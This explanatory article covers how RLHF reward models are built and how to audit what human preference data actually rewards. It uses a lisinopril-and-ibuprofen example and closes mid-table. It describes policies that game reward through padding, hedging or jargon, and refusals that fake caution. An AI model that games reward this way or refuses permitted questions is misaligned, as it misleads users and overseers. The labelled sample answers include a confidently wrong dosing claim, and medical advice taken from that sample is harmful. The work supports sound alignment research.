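# Can training on human preferences make AI answers specific, mechanistic and safe? How to find out what the reward model rewards

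## How human preferences become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, but a likely continuation of a question isn't always a good answer to it. Although nobody can write a formula for a good answer, people can usually pick the better of two answers. RLHF converts many such choices into a score that further training can increase.

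Training on human preferences does not necessarily improve the qualities a developer wants. These target qualities may include being specific, explaining the mechanism behind a fact and warning of real dangers. People may choose answers for these qualities, or for features that merely tend to accompany them, such as length, jargon or a confident tone. These surface proxies can enter at several points in the training.

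### Collecting the comparisons

Two OpenAI projects gave the method its familiar form. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, trained a model on people's choices between summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to requests of all kinds and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this method as the standard one, but adds that production teams usually repeat it, continuing to update the data and the reward models.

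For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The trained models then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair goes into the preference data, the record of which answer to a prompt a rater preferred. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so on more than a quarter of comparisons the label depended on which contractor gave it.

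A label also means only that the rater preferred one answer to the other, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so both answers may be wrong.

The rater is now often another AI model. Lambert calls AI feedback a default method and puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for an AI judgment. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, used labels from the open model Qwen 3 235B. The mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Bias is the bigger worry here because noise tends to average out over many comparisons, whereas a judge's slight preference for long answers skews the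 labels in the same direction every time.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Developers fit it to the preference data with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the first answer scores 2.0 and the second scores 1.0, the difference is 1, and the formula gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

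Training then adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It computes a loss for each comparison, −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), and changes the model to lower it. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the first answer, as the model predicted, and about four times as large, 1.31, if the rater picked the second.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged.

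To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained each model on four of them. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. That is close to the rate at which labelers agree with each other. However, a model can reach this level of accuracy by scoring the wrong feature.

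### Training the policy

The model that writes the answers is the policy. In the last stage it answers new prompts, the reward model scores what it wrote, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × drift from the starting model

The drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy has not changed.

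The penalty stops the policy from putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the best policy would do this even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

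The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a vague answer 80% of the time and a specific one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 1, the weight of the specific answer rises from 0.20 to 0.20 × 2.72 = 0.54, and after rescaling the model gives it 40% of the time. With β = 0.5 it gives the specific answer 65% of the time, with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%, and with β = 10 only 22%. The smaller β is, the less extra reward it takes to move the model a given distance from its starting point, so when β is small even a slight preference in the reward model can determine nearly all the answers.

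The size of the scores therefore matters, not just their order. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

In practice, training only approximates this optimum. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) states the same objective as InstructGPT, but the algorithms have changed since then. The paper notes that recent methods often omit the critic, an extra network that estimates the expected reward.

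Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimum to express the reward as β × log(new probability / original probability) plus a term that depends on Z. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the preference data with the Bradley-Terry loss.

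DPO still learns an implicit reward from the same comparisons. If those comparisons favor a surface proxy, leaving out the reward model does not remove the problem.

### Why the comparisons leave the reward open

A comparison records which answer won. It does not record why.

In a hypothetical example, a rater compares two answers to each of ten questions like "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" One answer gives a definite time and the conditions for it, and the other is general. The specific answer is also 200 words longer every time, and it wins all ten comparisons.

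One reward function that fits these data gives 2 points for being specific and ignores length. Another gives 1 point per 100 words and ignores everything else. Both put the winner 2 points ahead in every pair, so both give each observed result a probability of 88% and have the same loss. Any weighted average of the two also has that loss. The two functions would disagree on an eleventh pair, with a specific answer of 40 words and a vague one of 340. The first gives the specific answer an 88% chance of winning, and the second gives it 5%. Even a thousand more comparisons like the first ten would fit both functions equally well, but a few like the eleventh would help to choose between them.

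The general problem is well known in reward learning theory. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes how several reward functions can fit the same data source even with infinite data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, like the added constant, but Lamparth and colleagues point to a harmful kind, in which nothing in the data distinguishes a spurious feature from a relevant one.

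Another difficulty is that raters who skim two answers may choose out of habit, such as by picking the one that looks more thorough. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate what raters value on reflection from what they noticed and what they pick by default. For any candidate set of rewards, some pattern of defaults produces the same choices. A bigger reward model or more labels of the same kind cannot fix this alone. The result applies to labels that developers collect passively, and does not rule out using specially designed comparisons to distinguish between these explanations.

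None of this would matter much if reward models picked the right explanation anyway. They sometimes don't. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. All the information needed to work out the true reward was available to the models, and on held-out comparisons they were right 93% to 98% of the time. The researchers then trained one robot policy on each learned reward and one on the true reward:

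| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the feeding task's training examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving closer to the mouth also meant moving further toward the back of the head. The reward model learned to reward movement toward the back of the head, and the robot learned to move the spoon toward the head and even past it. The arms were simulated and the labels computer-generated, so the success rates do not carry over to chat models. But the problem has the same structure as the ten egg questions, and the reward model's high accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal it.

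Language models show signs of the same looseness. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that training a policy to score well with one reward model does not necessarily raise its score from another reward model trained on the same data. If the data had determined what to reward, the two should have largely agreed. Where the data leave this open, the language model underlying the reward model can determine what it rewards. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language model. The Llama-based reward models initially favored words about agency, while the Gemma-based ones favored words about communion, meaning ties with other people. More preference data narrowed the gap, but the base model could still have a substantial effect after training on very large amounts of it.

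### Three places where a quality can be lost

A target quality has to survive three steps to reach the finished model, and it can drop out at any of them.

A quality we want in answers may never get into the labels, because raters do not reward it. Sometimes their instructions put something else first. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers prioritize helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Raters' own tastes can also affect the labels. According to OpenAI's post on *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest summaries the limit allowed. The model's summaries beat the human-written ones in 70% of comparisons, and in 65% after the researchers controlled for length, so length explained some of the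 gain but not most of it.

Or the raters do reward the quality and the reward model learns something else from their choices, as in the egg questions.

Alternatively, the reward model does reward the quality, but the policy learns an easier way to score, meaning one the starting model already uses more often. Suppose the starting model pads its answer 10% of the time and explains the real mechanism 1% of the time, and the reward model gives one extra point for either. With β = 0.5, the formula for the optimum multiplies both rates by the same factor, so padding rises to 43% of answers and real explanation to about 4%. Padding is still ten times as common. Harder training against an imperfect reward can even make answers worse while the score keeps rising.

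You can't tell from the finished model's answers which step failed. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes gave "long hedging answers to simple questions". The labelers may have liked hedging in general, or they may have liked it only on hard questions and the reward model extended the preference to easy ones. Or the policy may have learned that hedging was a safe way to get reward. Each explanation calls for a different fix, so the sections below define the qualities and then check the human comparisons, the reward model and the trained policy, in that order.

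## What counts as a specific, mechanistic and safe answer, and what only looks like one

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) collected three votes on each of many pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Leaving out ties, it scored a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so votes cast by coin toss would average 75%. Agreement was 85.7% when one answer was vaguer than the other, though the researchers themselves cast those votes. When one answer was longer, agreement was 71.9%, no better than chance.

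Raters need narrower questions than "which is better?" A usable definition lets two people mark the same answer yes or no and point to the sentence that decided it. One everyday question is enough to test such definitions: can someone who takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, also take ibuprofen?

### What the medicine sources support

Each of the kidney's filters has one vessel that brings blood in and another that carries it out. When blood flow is low, substances called prostaglandins widen the incoming vessel, and the outgoing vessel narrows. Both changes maintain the pressure that drives filtering. Ibuprofen, a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), blocks the prostaglandins, and lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, stops the outgoing vessel from narrowing. *NSAIDs and Acute Kidney Injury* (2013), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, describes this mechanism and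 adds that the prostaglandins matter when blood flow to the kidney is already low, which is not the case in young, healthy people.

The warning on a current US label, RemedyRepack's *LISINOPRIL tablets, for oral use* (2026), fits that account. Taking the two drugs together may harm the kidneys of patients who are elderly, are short of fluid (for instance from taking a diuretic, or water pill) or already have poor kidney function. The harm can include acute kidney failure but is usually reversible, and doctors should monitor these patients' kidneys. NSAIDs may also weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* covers more patients. Its reasons to ask a doctor first include high blood pressure and heart disease, which together cover every use on the lisinopril label.

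For most people the risk is small. I.M. Matters (2013), a publication of the American College of Physicians, summarized a study of 487,372 British patients on blood-pressure drugs, who had about 7 acute kidney injuries per 10,000 person-years. Adding an NSAID to either an ACE inhibitor or a diuretic was not associated with a higher rate, but adding one to both was associated with a 31% higher rate. Older patients on both drugs are at higher risk. Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025), in *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, studied Japanese patients with a median age of 78 who took a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor or similar drug. Those who added an NSAID had 20.0 injuries per 1,000 person-years, compared with 9.6 for those who did not. If those rates held steady, one in 2,600 such patients would have an injury during a week on the NSAID,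 compared with one in 5,400 during a week without it.

### Specific answers and invented or irrelevant figures

An answer is specific if it commits to claims that someone could find false and that settle what this user asked.

The first half of the definition concerns how much a claim rules out. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures the information in a claim by how far it narrows the possibilities. For example, "born in London" narrows the set of all people to those born there. A vague answer rules out almost nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues contrast the specific answer that exercise reduces visceral fat, "lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", with the vague answer that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". They suggest that vague statements may draw fewer penalties because they are harder to prove wrong.

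The second half excludes precise facts that don't help. For example, the US approved lisinopril in 1988. That is true, exact and easy to check, but it doesn't help somebody with a headache. An invented figure is harder to spot because it is relevant to the question. But a false figure doesn't help answer it, so the rater has to look the number up.

In practice a rater can ask what finding would prove the claim wrong, and whether the user would then do something different.

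### Mechanistic answers and technical vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a mechanism as explaining an outcome through its parts or earlier causes, what they do and how they are organized. For rating, an answer is mechanistic if it states a causal chain whose steps support the conclusion, and if changing those steps would change the conclusion.

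The kidney account passes this test. If ibuprofen didn't affect prostaglandins, this reason for avoiding it would disappear. Because prostaglandins matter most when blood flow is low, a user who knows the causal chain can also recognize a risk the answer never mentioned, such as taking ibuprofen during a stomach bug that causes dehydration.

Technical vocabulary can make an answer seem to explain a mechanism when it doesn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example in which physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". In plain words, exercise keeps blood pressure steady by regulating blood pressure. Translating an answer this way quickly shows whether it gives a cause. Raters should do this before choosing, because people tend to like technical explanations even when the technical part is irrelevant. Technical terms are not a problem in themselves.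 "Afferent arteriole", for example, is the right name for the vessel into the filter, and a doctor might prefer it.

AI researchers also use "mechanistic" for the study of the computations inside a network. Here it describes only the text of an answer. An explanation of how the kidney works can be correct regardless of which computations inside the model produced it.

### Safe answers, hedges and stock warnings

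A safe answer names the actual danger, who faces it and what to do, in proportion to the risk. The lisinopril label covers the first three in a few lines. The NHS's *Lisinopril* page lists painkillers such as ibuprofen among nine kinds of medicine that "may not mix well" with lisinopril, but doesn't explain why or say who is at risk. That may be enough for an overview, but someone who had asked about ibuprofen would learn only that taking it with lisinopril might be a problem. A proportionate answer also rules out dangers that don't apply. The NHS's older page, *Taking lisinopril with other medicines and herbal supplements*, warns against aspirin for pain relief but adds that a low dose of 75 mg a day is safe, which matters to the many people who take it for their hearts.

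"Consult a professional" is a stock warning unless the answer gives a reason specific to the question. The ibuprofen label, for example, lists taking a diuretic and having kidney disease as reasons to ask a doctor.

Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" also look like caution. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested how well they mark a model's mistakes. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer, picking the more hedged one as the mistake would be correct about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

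A condition is often more useful than a hedge. "It is risky if you take a diuretic" lets users check whether the risk applies to them, which "it might be risky" does not. The lisinopril question leaves out the user's age, kidney health and other medicines, and a careful answer would say what depends on them. In the same study, models attempted 471 answers to questions with missing context, and only 27 of those answers stated an assumption or noted what was missing.

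### Seven answers to the lisinopril question

The following target answer has all three qualities:

> You can often take ibuprofen with lisinopril for a few days at the lowest dose that works, but it's safest to check with a pharmacist or doctor first. Ibuprofen stops the vessels leading into the kidney's filters from widening, and lisinopril stops the vessels leading out from narrowing, so the pressure that drives filtering can drop. Young, healthy people usually tolerate this. The combination can cause sudden kidney failure, mainly in people who are 60 or older, are dehydrated, take a diuretic (water pill), or have kidney disease or heart failure. If any of these applies to you, it's safest to avoid ibuprofen unless your doctor agrees. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is generally a safer choice.

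The advice on diuretics follows bpac NZ, which tells prescribers to warn patients on this combination not to take NSAIDs they obtained themselves. The advice on acetaminophen comes from Patient.info's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?*, which is about another ACE inhibitor.

The padded answer is exactly as long, at 94 words:

> Thank you for this important question. Many people take lisinopril for their blood pressure, and many people also take ibuprofen for pain from time to time. Because both medicines are so common, it makes sense to ask whether someone can take them together. When you combine any two medicines, it is always worth thinking about what each of them does. With that in mind, people who take lisinopril can often take ibuprofen as well for a few days. I hope this gives you a clear and complete picture of how the two medicines interact.

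The answer makes only one useful claim, which is that people who take lisinopril can often take ibuprofen as well for a few days. That claim would fit in 14 words. The other 80 words make the answer look thorough but don't mention the danger of taking both drugs.

The remaining five are shorter:

| Version | Answer | What it has | What it fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Ibuprofen and lisinopril can interact in a number of ways. The combination may affect blood pressure, the kidneys and general health, and your age, lifestyle and medical history all play a role. | Truth, and a mention of the kidneys | Specificity, by covering many topics |
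| Jargon | Concomitant NSAID use modulates renal hemodynamics through cyclooxygenase-dependent pathways and attenuates the antihypertensive efficacy of ACE inhibition. | One specific claim, that ibuprofen weakens lisinopril's effect | Mechanism, by naming pathways without explaining what happens in them |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but it might be fine for some people, although it could perhaps cause problems for others. | None of the three qualities | Caution |
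| Refusal | I can't give medical advice. Please consult a healthcare professional before taking any medicine. | A sensible next step, but no reason to take it | Caution |
| Confidently wrong | Yes. Take ibuprofen four hours after lisinopril and the two cannot interact, because the lisinopril has left your blood by then. | A direct answer that a rater can check | Specificity and mechanism, with an invented figure and a false cause |

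The last answer is the most dangerous and comes closest to passing. Its advice would follow if lisinopril left the blood in four hours, but patients take lisinopril once a day because a single dose works for a full day. A rater who checks only whether an answer contains a number and a "because" would score it above the vague answer, even though the vague answer is true.

### Where the qualities conflict

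Each detail added to an answer is another chance to be wrong. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard said the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures were taken nearly two decades earlier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. Goren and colleagues point out that the sentence would have been true and still informative without the claim to be first.

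Their method makes that kind of cut automatically. It splits an answer into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For a doubtful claim, the model writes a series of less specific versions, and the method keeps the most specific one that reaches a set confidence level. A birth date of July 24, 1897 might become July 1897, or just 1897. On the researchers' measure of the trade-off between errors and lost information, this did up to 35.61% better than deleting the doubtful claims. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) found a similar trade-off on two sets of factual questions.

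Backing off can also hide ignorance. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that it could make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone", and recommends reporting both how specific the answers remain and how well the evidence supports them. Rating instructions can instead encourage unjustified specificity. Goren and colleagues note that annotators are often told to favor specific answers, which gives a model no credit for backing off when it should.

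Explaining the mechanism takes 26 of the target answer's 94 words, and a user who wants a quick yes or no may not want them. A mechanism can also make a danger sound bigger than it is. Someone who knew only the kidney mechanism would expect lisinopril to add to ibuprofen's risk. Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, compared periods on and off these kinds of drugs in 92,880 patients. The rate of kidney injury was about 3.3 times as high on an NSAID as on none of the drugs, and adding an ACE inhibitor or similar drug brought no significant further increase. The worrying combination was an NSAID with a diuretic. The patients had a median age of 79 and the study excluded as-needed prescriptions, so it doesn't establish the risk for a 40-year-old with an occasional headache. It is still a good reason to give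 the diuretic more prominence than the mechanism alone would suggest.

Warnings also take up space in an answer. The main list of reasons to ask a doctor first on the ibuprofen label has eight entries, and the label also warns about allergy, stomach bleeding, heart attack and stroke. An answer that repeated all of this would be accurate, but the user might never reach the part about diuretics.

Developers should therefore rank the qualities before rating starts. Otherwise two raters who see the same things in an answer may choose differently, because one gives priority to the warning and the other to the direct answer. For a medical question, a reasonable order might be truth, then any serious danger, then a direct answer, then the mechanism. For a question such as why the sky is blue, the mechanism is the direct answer, so it would rank higher.

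### Why a look-alike can still be informative

Good explanations tend to be longer. Suppose half of a model's answers explain a real mechanism, and 80% of those answers run past 100 words, compared with 40% of the others. Judging by length alone, an answer over 100 words has a 67% chance of explaining a real mechanism, and a shorter one has a 25% chance. Length is therefore useful evidence for a reward model that can't reliably recognize a mechanism, although it adds nothing for a rater who has already checked the causal chain. If the policy learns to pad every answer past 100 words, length stops being evidence, and the chance for a long answer falls to 50%.

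Forcing the reward to have no relation to length would be a mistake. A good reward model should score the 94-word target answer above the bare 14-word claim, which a reward unrelated to length would tend not to do. It should not score the 94-word padded answer above that claim, as a reward for length alone would.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use human choices as the benchmark. In their matched pairs for length, people chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, so they argue that a reward model should choose it about that often. Human choices are an imperfect standard, since raters have habits of their own, but some of those choices may have been sound. The researchers asked a model to lengthen answers and change nothing else, but in their example about exercise, the longer answer also adds "at least 30 minutes daily" and the names of two kinds of exercise. Someone who preferred it may have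 wanted those details rather than the extra words.

Hedges are also partly informative, since the hedged answers in *Wrong with Confidence* were wrong more often than the others. A reward that penalized every hedge would teach a model to drop this weak warning, but rewarding every hedge would teach it to hedge correct answers too.

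## Checking what the human comparisons reward

Raters' choices may already fail to reward a target quality. Developers can check for this before they train anything by using the preference data to estimate how much each feature of an answer raises its chance of winning when the other features stay the same.

### Regressing choices on features

The analyst starts by measuring features of both answers, for example by counting words and list items and having a person or a model score how specific each answer is. Subtracting one answer's values from the other's then removes the influence of the question. A question about tax law draws longer answers than a greeting does, and it may also draw lower ratings, but both answers in a pair face the same question. Last comes a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the choices from the differences:

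log-odds that answer 1 wins = b₁ × difference in specificity + b₂ × difference in length

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, so log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of winning. The regression is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of named features in place of the reward, so it works as a small reward model whose weights anyone can read.

In a hypothetical example, raters compare a specific answer with a vague one in each of 100 pairs:

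| | Pairs | Wins for the specific answer | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific answer is longer | 80 | 60 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Specific answer is shorter | 20 | 5 | 25% | −1.10 |
| All pairs | 100 | 65 | 65% | 0.62 |

These raters picked the longer answer three times out of four and ignored specificity, even though the specific answers won 65% of the time overall. Adding length to the regression shows this. Length is coded as +1 when the specific answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The difference in specificity is 1 in every pair, so the first two rows give b₁ + b₂ = 1.10 and b₁ − b₂ = −1.10. Solving these gives b₁ = 0 for specificity and b₂ = 1.10 for length.

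The regression can separate the two explanations because the specific answer was shorter in 20 of the pairs. If the specific answer had won 12 of those 20, b₁ would be 0.75 and b₂ only 0.35. The egg questions had no such pairs, so no regression could have separated the explanations there.

A hundred pairs also give an imprecise estimate. The 95% interval for b₁ runs from about −0.57 to 0.57, so a specific answer might still beat an equally long vague one 64% of the time. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the 95% interval for that win rate would be 46% to 54%.

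More data will not help if the measure of specificity is bad. Suppose raters always chose the answer with more useful detail, and that answer was the longer one in 80% of pairs. If the program's specificity score was no better than a coin toss at identifying the more detailed answer, the regression would give specificity a weight of 0 and length a weight of 1.39, even though the raters cared only about detail.

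### What people said mattered and what their ratings tracked

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, ran a check of this kind on PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important seven attributes of AI answers were to them. Each participant then held several conversations. In each, up to four of 21 models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated answers.

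The researchers wrote a program to measure twelve features of each answer. Seven of the features stood in for the attributes in the survey, and the other five were things the survey never mentioned. The regression compared answers to the same prompt and held constant which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. The last column of the table gives the change in rating when a feature rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between answers to the same prompt:

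| Feature the program measured | Survey attribute it stood for | Average stated importance (0–100) | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | None | – | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | – | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | – | +1.93 |
| Coherence (few visible defects) | Well written | 86.8 | +1.58 |
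| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Reflects my values | 54.2 | +0.83 |
| Phrases that introduce viewpoints | Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | +0.65 |
| Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | Factual and informative | 88.7 | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | None | – | +0.19 |
| Phrases of praise or validation | None | – | +0.09 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Creative | 69.8 | −0.07 |
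| Caution phrases | Safe | 80.5 | +0.05 |

Length had the largest effect, although the survey did not ask about it. People rated safety 80.5 out of 100, but caution phrases made almost no difference. None of these effects is huge. In a typical conversation the best and worst answers were 52 points apart, and adding all twelve features to the regression raised the explained variation from 19.5% to 25.6%. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the length effect fell to 1.84 points.

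The program uses a count of numerals and capitalized words as its stand-in for "factual and informative", so its results don't establish that people claim to want facts and then reward padding. By that count, the target answer about lisinopril scores about 1, for its single "60", while the jargon version scores about 12, because of "NSAID" and "ACE". Chen and colleagues found that the count had almost no relation to how factual participants thought their chosen answer was. Of the features, length tracked that impression most closely. So the 5.56 points for length may include a reward for real information that the program didn't detect. They may also come from people mistaking length for information, and these data can't separate the two.

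The researchers then asked whether people who cared more about an attribute also rewarded it more. The result depended on how they measured the attribute:

- With the program's stand-ins, the average link was 0.00 points.
- With a combination of all twelve features, weighted to predict what participants perceived, it was 0.33.
- With other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote the answer, it was 0.85.

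Each figure is the number of extra rating points participants gave for a one-standard-deviation increase in an attribute, for each standard deviation by which they ranked that attribute above their own average. The last result held up when the researchers resampled the participants (95% interval 0.15 to 1.13). It disappeared when they deliberately matched priorities with the wrong attributes, which suggests that it was not just a general liking for good models.

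We can therefore learn something about people's ratings from their stated priorities. But the measure that worked was other people's impressions, which can be wrong in the same way. If most participants mistake long answers for factual ones, people who value facts will favor models that write long answers.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, but participants' rankings of the seven attributes did not predict how much they rewarded it. A developer who wants to know whether raters like long answers should ask them about length, since a question about helpfulness won't reveal it. The exact figures may not apply to current models, because PRISM capped the length of answers, and half of them had 57 words or fewer.

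### Finding features that nobody listed

Chen and colleagues had to choose in advance which features to measure, but the method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) finds them automatically.

It begins by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a list that represents how the two answers differ, but no one can read it. The researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild this list from only a few active features. It has 32 features for each dataset, with about four active for any one pair of answers. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.

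Next, a language model receives five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in plain words, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another model applies it to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if those judgments match the feature's actual values better than chance would explain.

The last step is to regress the choice on each feature, controlling for the difference in word count. This shows how much the feature changes an answer's win rate when length stays the same.

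The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying raters. They show which preferences the data could reveal. If both answers in every pair are equally specific, raters' choices can't train a model to be specific. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they refused. In another dataset, Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect different values, and those differed more in content.

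Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven feedback datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. Each dataset has at least one feature related to specificity:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Answers the prompt directly with substantive content | +41 |
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete suggestions instead of ethical or philosophical critiques | +36 |
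| HH-RLHF | Includes specific, actionable details | +6 |
| Arena | Gives structured, detailed content with examples and tools | +3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a specific tactic or example | +1 |
| Reddit | Gives concrete, actionable advice | 0 |
| PRISM | Gives concrete, actionable suggestions | −1 |

The two large effects come from comparisons in which the other answer largely missed the question. The effect is small or absent for features that describe only added concreteness. Raters clearly reward answers that address the question, but these data give much weaker evidence that they reward specificity beyond that. None of the 160 features the method named across the seven datasets distinguishes a causal explanation from a list of facts.

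The descriptions need to be checked against the pairs themselves. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, and the pairs suggest this was because sustainability was usually off topic. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, got advice to rent or buy secondhand. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to score answers about sustainability lower even when a user asks about it.

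On average, the features captured 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. Results can also change with the method. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found higher ratings for lists, while Movva and colleagues estimated a 5-point preference for answers without lists or steps. Their feature mixes lists with other things, and their regression did not control for which model wrote the answer.

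### How Arena voters treat refusals

Arena is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. The strongest effect in its data was that refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. A refusal of a harmless request deserves to lose, but in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found models correctly refusing toxic requests and voters choosing the answer that complied.

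Raters for other datasets had the opposite preference to Arena voters. Answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points in HH-RLHF, and answers that fulfilled a harmful request lost 34 in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety research. A developer who mixes these datasets with Arena votes is training on contradictory labels.

To test how the Arena votes affect a reward model, the researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They trained reward models on the original and edited votes, then tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Accuracy on its safety questions rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with the edited ones, where guessing would give 25%. Performance on the other questions did not change detectably.

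This is stronger evidence than a regression, because the researchers changed only the labels. The original model did much worse than guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Correcting a small set of votes undid much of that, but the edited model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. If a pair contains only an unsafe answer and a bare refusal, swapping its label can teach a model which is worse, but it can't teach the model to prefer a useful warning to a refusal.

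The same votes affect public rankings of models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena scores with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Confident tone and the errors raters miss

So far the question has been what raters prefer. But they may also misjudge what is in front of them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by telling models to write either in a cautious, uncertain way or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked the errors in each answer and could use Wikipedia or Google to check facts. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

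| Tone the model was told to use | Errors according to the crowd | Errors according to the researchers |
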